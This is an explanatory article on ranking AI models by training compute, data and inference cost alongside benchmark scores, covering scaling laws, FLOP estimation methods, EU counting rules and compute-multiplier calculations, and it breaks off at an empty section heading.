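# Comparing AI systems by compute, data and time instead of benchmark score alone

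## What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a benchmark score is usually the share of them that an AI system gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a system, and public leaderboards rank systems by them. A score doesn't show how much computation went into the system, how much text it learned from, how long training took, or how long the system worked on each question. These amounts vary widely between systems. Two language models released within six weeks of each other in 2024 tied on a hard science test, although one had taken about eighteen times as much computation to train. A ranking that accounts for such differences may not look much like the leaderboard.

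### The basic quantities

Most of these comparisons concern large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers measure training data in tokens and computation in FLOPs, which are floating-point operations such as additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. By the usual rule of thumb, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training the largest models of 2024 took more than 10^25 FLOPs.

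In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models fresh from pretraining with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The models without post-training came fairly close on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but fell far short on hard maths problems. A maths score therefore depends a good deal on post-training, which a count of pretraining compute leaves out.

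The usual measure of success during pretraining is loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it also falls as predictions improve. This model has a perplexity of 10, the same uncertainty as a guess among ten equally likely tokens.

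Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Users can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or by asking for many attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and rose faster for models trained with more compute. So one model can have many scores on the same test, depending on how much inference compute it uses.

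### Why equal steps cost equal multiples

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, so that they can predict loss or score from compute, model size or data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that one simple form fitted images, video and mathematical problems alike:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

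L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because text often has several reasonable next words and so can't be predicted perfectly. The rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows.

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP removes the same fraction of the reducible loss as going from 10^24 to 10^25, although the later step takes a hundred times as much compute. This is why charts nearly always have a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. If the reducible loss is also on a logarithmic axis, the power law is a straight line.

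Loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the exponent α for text at about 0.05, using a version of the formula without a term for irreducible loss. At that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05), or 2^20). The exponent is higher for other kinds of data. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues got 0.19, so about 40 times the compute halves the reducible loss.

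The evidence is mixed on whether the last small improvements in loss are worth paying for. Small differences in loss can hide differences that people care about. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to sort photographs into categories, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the original loss had almost reached its floor. They could not meaningfully estimate the floor for language models.

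A benchmark score also differs from a loss in that it ranges from the score a model would get by guessing up to 100%, so it tends to trace an S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula −log Q = A/C^α to smaller training runs, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. On multiple-choice tests, they rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. They then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also found S-shaped curves when they looked at the best scores among thousands of released models at each level of pretraining compute.

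The S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. A large increase in compute may not raise the score at all near the bottom of the curve, and it adds few points near the top because the score is already close to its maximum.

### Scores plotted against compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots the benchmark scores of released models against their estimated training compute, using data from the research institute Epoch AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP barely beat guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the format of the questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition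 math problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

The models in the accompanying tables came out between June 2023 and October 2024, though Denain also mentions a few others, such as DeepSeek-R1. The slopes describe that generation, in which a 12-point lead on GPQA Diamond corresponded roughly to a tenfold increase in compute. This is a crude compute multiplier (how many times less compute one method needs than another to reach the same result).

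Individual models stray a long way from the line. Two pairs from Epoch AI's tables show how far:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | GPQA Diamond | 42% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | GPQA Diamond | 42% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | MATH Level 5 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | MATH Level 5 | 58% |

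By Denain's slope, Nemotron should have scored about 15 points higher than DeepSeek-V2 because it used 18 times as much compute, but it scored no higher. Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama 3-70B by 36 points with nearly the same compute, a larger gain than two tenfold increases in compute would normally bring. A leaderboard shows the first pair as equal and the second as far apart, but it doesn't show how much compute any of the models used.

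The plots also have weaknesses. Only 20 of the 48 entries in the GPQA Diamond table have a compute estimate. The entries without one include all of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's o1-preview, which has the highest score in the table. The slopes are therefore based mostly on models whose developers disclosed model size and data. Where developers disclosed little, the estimates are imprecise. For GPT-4, for example, the 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a fivefold range.

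Compute and methods improved during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, a problem Epoch AI researchers ran into in a 2024 study of 231 language models. Part of the 12 points may be due to better methods that arrived along with bigger budgets.

Later results suggest that methods matter a lot. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. A year earlier, Llama 3.1-405B scored 51%, with the most compute of any model in Denain's table that had a compute estimate. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about a thousand times as much, far more than any developer added in a year.

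### Four questions behind one ranking

People use leaderboards to answer at least four questions:

1. Which system is best now?
2. Which system learned most from its resources?
3. Which system would be best if its developer scaled it up?
4. How cheaply can one get a given capability?

Raw scores are the right evidence for which system is best now. A customer who wants the most capable model on the market can ignore what it cost to train. But which model is best depends on the task. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch estimates from many benchmarks. It scored 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

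Finding out which system learned most from its resources requires holding those resources fixed or correcting for them. Qwen2.5-72B looks far better than Llama 3-70B by this measure, at least in maths. The comparison doesn't explain why, because a better training method, cleaner data or heavy practice on maths problems would each produce the same result.

It is hard to predict from a leaderboard which method will do best after scaling up, because the prediction requires a curve for each method and the leaderboard gives only one point. Suppose two methods have the same loss floor and, on today's budget, method A has a reducible loss of 1.0 and method B has 1.1. If reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, then B catches up once both have about seven times the compute. At a hundred times the compute, B's reducible loss is 0.69 and A's is 0.79.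 These numbers are invented, but a table of current scores could not rule them out.

Fixing a benchmark score and finding the least training compute that reaches it shows how much compute a given capability requires. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that this requirement falls around sixfold a year. The institute's earlier study of 231 models found that it halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The two estimates measure different things, since the earlier one used pretraining loss and left out gains from post-training. Both cover only training, and a model that took little compute to train may still need a lot of inference compute for each answer.

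### Early calls for reporting cost

In July 2019, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues objected in *Green AI* that leaderboards reported accuracy but not cost, which let well-funded laboratories in effect buy stronger results. They wrote the cost of a result as proportional to E × D × H, the product of the cost of processing one example (E), the size of the training set (D) and the number of tuning experiments (H). When they sampled 60 papers from leading conferences, they found that between 75% and 90%, depending on the conference, aimed at accuracy. They wanted papers to carry a "price tag" and reviewers to treat efficiency as an achievement in its own right. They were largely concerned about carbon emissions and the exclusion of researchers without large budgets.

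Two months later, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), by an overlapping group, made the case on logical grounds. Trying more hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training starts, usually turns up a better result, so the best score depends on how many settings the researcher has the resources to try. The paper proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of that number. In one test, the researchers tuned two programs to judge the sentiment of sentences. With fewer than ten tries, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better in expectation. With more, a neural network did, so the final scores alone would have made the neural network look better regardless of the number of tries.

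The same researchers concluded that a win by the system with the smaller tuning budget stands, since a bigger budget would only have helped it, but if the system with the larger budget wins, nobody can tell whether the method or the extra tuning made the difference. Readers at the time could seldom check which system had the larger budget. Of 50 papers the group drew at random from a 2018 conference, 14% reported running time and 10% reported the number of tuning trials.

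Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, then showed that the proposed estimator was biased and tended to underestimate, and they derived an unbiased one. Their correction changes how to draw the curve, but it is no reason to go back to a single score.

Agreeing on which measure of resource use to report proved harder. Schwartz and colleagues favoured counting floating-point operations, because electricity use and running time depend on the hardware and carbon emissions depend on the local power supply. They conceded that two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work. Six years later, *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review that shares the earlier paper's title, found that people still used the term "green AI" in different senses, some for efficiency in training alone and others for the whole life cycle of hardware, software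 and data.

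## Counting training compute across different hardware

Researchers can count a model's training compute in two ways. They can use the model's size and the amount of data to calculate how many operations the training run needed, or use the chips' speed and running time to calculate how many operations the chips carried out. The two counts should be close when a developer publishes all the details, but few developers do. Even careful counts can differ several-fold because people disagree about which operations to include.

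### Counting the arithmetic

The operation count is the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, and it comes from two steps:

1. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations.
2. In the backward pass, the training program works out how the loss would change if the model's numbers changed. It does this once for the parameters and once for the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4 more.

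The program then adjusts the parameters, but only once per batch of perhaps millions of tokens, so this adds almost nothing to the total compute.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this rule of thumb to compare language models of the time. The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in the text, because attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in those models. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the rule is less accurate for long documents. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a formula from the chipmaker NVIDIA gives 2.65 trillion operations per token on texts of 8,192 tokens, compared with 2.43 trillion from the rule of thumb. On texts of 131,072 tokens, NVIDIA's formula gives up to 5.7 trillion.

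Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, so their totals need doubling before they can be compared with those from papers that count two.

### Counting the machines

The hardware count multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can do in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's account of its methods, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%.

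Engineers can work out utilisation from how fast a run processes its data. Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama model processed about 380 tokens per second on each chip, from which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilisation of 49%. That calculation uses the number of operations per token, so a hardware count that relies on a published utilisation figure already depends on an operation count, and the two methods are less independent than they look. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, since outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

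### One model counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published nearly every input. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports the parameters, tokens and utilisation. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers all three model sizes, lists the chip hours. NVIDIA publishes the peak speed of the H100 chips Meta used.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
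| Parameters | 405 billion | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| H100 hours | 30.84 million | Meta |
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion FLOP per second | NVIDIA |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

The operation count is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure. The hardware count, at 40% utilisation, is (30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40, or 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% higher.

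Most of the gap comes from work the rule of thumb leaves out. Adding attention with NVIDIA's formula raises the operation count to about 4.1 × 10^25. Near the end of training, Meta also used roughly 800 billion tokens of longer texts, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion, and these tokens add at least another 0.2 × 10^25 operations. The chip hours may also include post-training.

Downtime could instead lower the hardware count. Meta's chips did useful training for a little over 90% of the elapsed time, and interruptions such as faulty chips took up the rest. If the 30.84 million hours include that lost time, the count could drop to about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The choice of utilisation matters about as much, since 38% gives 4.2 × 10^25 and 43% gives 4.7 × 10^25. With these corrections the two counts overlap, and about 4 × 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the model's training compute.

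The same method does much worse on the smallest model in the family. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives an operation count of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Its 1.46 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation give 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times as much. Utilisation of 14% would reconcile the two figures, but Meta published utilisation only for the 405B model, and the hours may also include work other than the main training run. Someone with only the chip hours could not have detected this discrepancy.

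### When equal counts are not equivalent

Even an exact FLOP count can mislead, because operations differ in kind.

**Number formats.** A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but arithmetic faster. The H100's peak speed doubles from 989 to 1,979 trillion operations per second when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA ran the training program for Llama 3.1 405B on 576 H100s in both formats. A training step took 17.5 seconds in 16-bit and 11.0 seconds in 8-bit, so the 8-bit step used 37% less chip time for the same number of operations. Utilisation fell from 55% to 44% because the actual speed rose by a factor of 1.6 while the theoretical peak doubled. An outsider who estimated the 8-bit run's operations from its chip time, wrongly assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would have counted less than half of them.

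The usual practice is to ignore the number format, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment for it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), which tested Llama models compressed to 4 bits, counted about 140 billion operations per token for the 70-billion-parameter version, or 2 per parameter, the same as for an uncompressed model. This keeps the counting simple but leaves out the money saved by using a smaller format. A developer who switches to 8-bit training can afford more operations for the same money, and a ranking by FLOP counts the extra operations as extra spending. If the model also learns slightly less per operation from the coarser arithmetic, the ranking will make the developer's method look worse than it is.

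NVIDIA advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. This figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips two of every four numbers because they are zero. Large training runs rarely use this mode. Estimating Llama 3.1 405B's training compute from chip hours with the sparse speed and 40% utilisation would give 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about double the right answer. Epoch AI uses the speed without sparsity when it makes such estimates.

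**Models that use only some of their parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through. Both Epoch and *UberWeb* (2026), which tabulates the training compute of a dozen open models, follow this rule. DeepSeek-V2, for example, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion per token. It was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so counting its active parameters gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure in Epoch's tables. Counting all its parameters would give eleven times as much and remove most of its apparent advantage over Nemotron-4 340B.

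**Repeated operations.** A training program must keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. When memory runs short, it can discard them and compute them again, which adds a second forward pass and raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a formula that uses the 8 from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software. The chips do a third more work without training the model any further. Engineers therefore distinguish hardware utilisation, which includes repeated operations, from model utilisation, which excludes them. Confusing them can inflate a hardware count by a third. This doesn't explain the gap for Llama 3.1 405B, since Meta avoided recomputation on texts of 8,192 tokens and reported model utilisation.

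### Fewer operations, slower model

A model that needs fewer operations doesn't always run faster. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared three common measures of cost: parameters, FLOPs (the number of floating-point operations) and speed. They tested two variants of the Transformer. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it does well for its number of parameters but needs a lot of computation. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, has a huge number of parameters but uses few of them at a time, so it looks poor for its size but very good for its FLOPs and speed. Which design is more efficient depends on the measure, and a researcher can make either look good by reporting only the measure that favours it.

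FLOP counts and speed come apart because a FLOP count ignores how many operations can run at the same time and how long the chip spends fetching numbers from memory. An appendix to *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) gives a stark example from image recognition:

| Model | Operations per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
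| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.39 billion | 510 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 billion | 536 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 billion | 95 |

On the same type of NVIDIA chip, EfficientNet-B0 runs slightly slower than ResNet-50, even though it needs less than a tenth of the operations. EfficientNet-B4 needs about as many operations as ResNet-50 but runs at less than a fifth of the speed. These figures are for running trained models, but training also depends on memory and parallel operation. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also reports that FLOP counts often fail to predict efficiency in practice.

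Speed depends on the chip, the software and the skill of the programmer, so it measures much more than the design of the model. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that chips and software also affect which research ideas survive. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if rival ideas are just as good. Hooker expected the problem to grow as chips became more specialised, because straying from established designs would become harder. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text generators. Chips tuned for Transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time.

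Comparing training methods by chip hours favors those that happen to suit today's chips. Comparing them by FLOP removes that advantage, but it also counts savings that may be impossible to obtain on existing hardware. Dehghani and colleagues sensibly concluded that no single measure is enough.

### Which computation belongs to the model

The training run for a model used in a product is only part of the computation its developer does. The total depends on whether one also counts earlier experiments, reinforcement learning, generating training data and training other models that helped develop it.

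Counting failed runs and experiments can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI normally counts only the final training run, and on that basis estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. With experiments included, Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

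Reinforcement learning belongs in the total because it changes the model. It is harder to count because the factor of roughly 6 operations per parameter per token covers only the learning step. Writing the answers that the model learns from takes another 2, and this applies even to answers that are discarded before the learning step. Chip hours are also hard to convert into operations, because writing answers uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining, so the same number of chip hours could represent very different amounts of computation.

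Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, raises a similar question. When Meta prepared post-training data for Llama 3, it generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. There is a case for counting the compute used on the rejected answers, because generating them helped to find the best one. For Llama 3.1 405B, including it would barely change the total. If the model wrote 30 answers of 1,000 tokens for each of the 25 million synthetic examples that Meta mentions, generating them all would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of pretraining compute.

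It can matter enormously for a small model that learns from a large one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Take an invented student with 8 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B:

| What one counts | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Plus writing the text | 8.6 × 10^23 |
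| Plus training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The largest total is about 800 times the smallest, for the same student with the same scores. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student seems excessive, because the teacher has its own users and may have other students. Leaving it out is reasonable if the question is how little compute someone needs to get this capability now that the teacher exists. But if the question is which training method makes the best use of compute, leaving it out makes the student's training look more efficient than it was, because the student's learning depended on the teacher's compute.

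### The European Union's counting rules

The EU needs a definition of training compute because its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. To decide whether a model crosses that line, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, subject to a list of exceptions:

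| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Training that directly updates the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other helper models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
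| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

Reinforcement learning counts under the European Commission's rules because it updates the model. The compute used to generate answers during that training most likely counts too, as compute spent on private synthetic data. Operations count equally regardless of number format. For models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

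The exception for public data is practical because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. But if the teacher's text were publicly accessible, the count for the invented student above would fall from 8.6 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, even though the computation was the same.

The European Commission's guidelines let developers count operations or chip hours, provided that they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The two counts for Llama 3.1 405B are close enough to meet this requirement, but one of the Commission's own examples suggests that the counts for other models won't be. In that example, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100 hours to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. The hours match those that Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* gets 5.4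 × 10^22 FLOP by counting operations, one-twelfth as much. The guidelines normally count a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, so the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold. Part of the difference may be because Meta trained the model partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, and running those models also adds to the chip hours.

The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act in August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

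### Estimating runs that developers keep secret

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their parameters, data or chip hours. Epoch AI, which maintains the main public database of training compute, fills the gaps using the available evidence. It uses the developer's own figure if there is one, otherwise an operation count, and failing that a hardware count. For the hardware count, it may have to guess the type of chip from the company and the year, or the utilisation from similar models.

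Each entry carries one of three labels, which stand for 90% confidence intervals:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31.

An estimate usually still counts as "confident" if only the utilisation figure is missing. Missing details about the number format can add more uncertainty. MedBERT's developers said they trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but they didn't say which format they used, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch gives the GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. But the data behind Denain's plots give GPT-4 a fivefold interval, which is far narrower than that label implies.

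With margins this wide, two models whose estimates differ threefold may have used the same amount of compute, even if both estimates are labelled "confident". The label is somewhat pessimistic because it also covers models whose developers reported everything, and the error for those is much smaller. Uncertainty is greatest for frontier models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In late November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Developers disclose so little that a twofold difference between such figures is weak evidence of a real difference in compute.

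When there is too little evidence about the hardware used to train a model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. The method assumes that the model being estimated is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. If it is twice as efficient, the estimate will be about twice the true figure, and the model's extra efficiency won't show in the results. Epoch therefore labels these estimates in its database and advises researchers to exclude them when studying how scores depend on compute.

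## Converting a gap in scores into a ratio of compute

Suppose model B scores ten points higher than model A but took ten times as much compute to train. To judge which developer used compute more efficiently, researchers need to know how much more compute a ten-point gain normally takes. They therefore convert the gap in scores into a ratio of compute and compare it with the actual ratio of training compute.

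### The compute multiplier

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this ratio as a function of compute, called the compute multiplier f(C). If an old training method uses compute C, a new one needs compute C/f(C) to match it on a fixed measure of performance such as loss. For example, if the old method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^20, then f(10^21) is 4. A value below 1 means the new method is worse. "Method" here covers everything except the amount of compute, including the design of the network and the balance between model size and data.

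The multiplier f depends on the compute budget C because some improvements help more at larger budgets. If a paper reports a single number, that number is either the value of f at one budget or based on the assumption that f is the same at every budget.

When performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the vertical gap between two methods' curves gives the difference in score at equal compute, and the horizontal gap gives the ratio of compute at equal score, which is the multiplier. The vertical gap is easier to measure, since it takes only one training run of each method at the same budget, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how steep the curves are. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for text, so a method that cuts the loss by 10% at every budget is equivalent to using (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8, times the compute. Henighan and colleagues found an exponent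 of 0.19 for small images, so a 10% cut in reducible loss is equivalent to using only 1.7 times the compute.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the best-known early measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They chose as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy.

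EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. Between the two models, the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved about every 16 months.

Another network in the study, VGG-11, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach each level of accuracy that AlexNet reached. Its compute multiplier relative to AlexNet is therefore below 1, even though a leaderboard would rank it higher.

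The figure of 44 depends a good deal on the accuracy target and the learning rate. AlexNet spent the last 28 of its 90 passes gaining 0.3 percentage points, so a target of 78.8% would have cut the result to 30. The learning rate, which sets how far the training program adjusts the parameters at each step, mattered even more. Lowering it smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

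The pace of improvement was more consistent than the exact multiple. At a harder target of 92.9%, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell tenfold over about four years, halving every 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, but their 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 months.

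### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute times the method's compute multiplier relative to a fixed reference method. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method four times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the AlexNet study, compares this calculation to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

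Hernandez and Brown used the idea to estimate how much effective compute had grown in the largest AI experiments. Physical compute in those experiments rose about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the AlexNet measurements gave a 25-fold gain in efficiency by 2018. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise. The estimate is speculative, as they said, because the efficiency gain was measured on small image classifiers, while the rise in physical compute was in systems such as AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had become about 60 times more efficient in three years.

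For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study of 231 models behind the eight-month halving time, built effective compute from two parts. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × N × D. Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are fitted rates of progress. Effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and better methods alone make it grow at the rate a + b. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

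In these formulas, the multiplier depends on the date and not on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues object that the measured rate of progress can then depend on the reference method. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays at 2 when measured against Transformers that use all their parameters for every token. An effective compute figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its reference method is known.

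### A worked example in log-odds

To convert benchmark scores into compute, one needs to know how fast scores normally rise with compute. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate from a regression on 809 models that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score on MMLU-Pro. So a gap in log-odds is worth

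M = 10^(gap / 0.79)

times the compute. For a rise from 60% to 70%:

1. The log-odds of 60% is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The log-odds of 70% is 0.847.
2. The gap is 0.442, and 0.442/0.79 is 0.56.
3. 10^0.56 is about 3.6.

A rise from 90% to 95% is half as many points, but its log-odds gap is 0.747, which corresponds to about 8.8 times the compute.

Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 70% using ten times as much compute. At the normal rate, B's lead should have taken only 3.6 times as much compute, so B is about 2.8 times less efficient than A despite its higher score.

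That reversal depends on the slope, and Mertens and colleagues get different slopes for different groups of models. Among major developers, the slope is 1.10 for the half of models with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. With a slope of 1.10, the ten-point gap is worth 2.5 times the compute, and B is 4 times less efficient than A. With a slope of 0.47, the gap is worth 8.8 times the compute, and B is 1.1 times less efficient. B would be the more efficient model with any slope below 0.44, which is less than two standard errors from the slope of 0.79 (standard error 0.19).

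The calculation also assumes scores corrected for guessing, as in the regression. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, raw scores of 60% and 70% become corrected scores of 47% and 60%. At the same slope, the gap between the corrected scores corresponds to 4.8 times the compute, instead of the 3.6 times calculated from the raw scores.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

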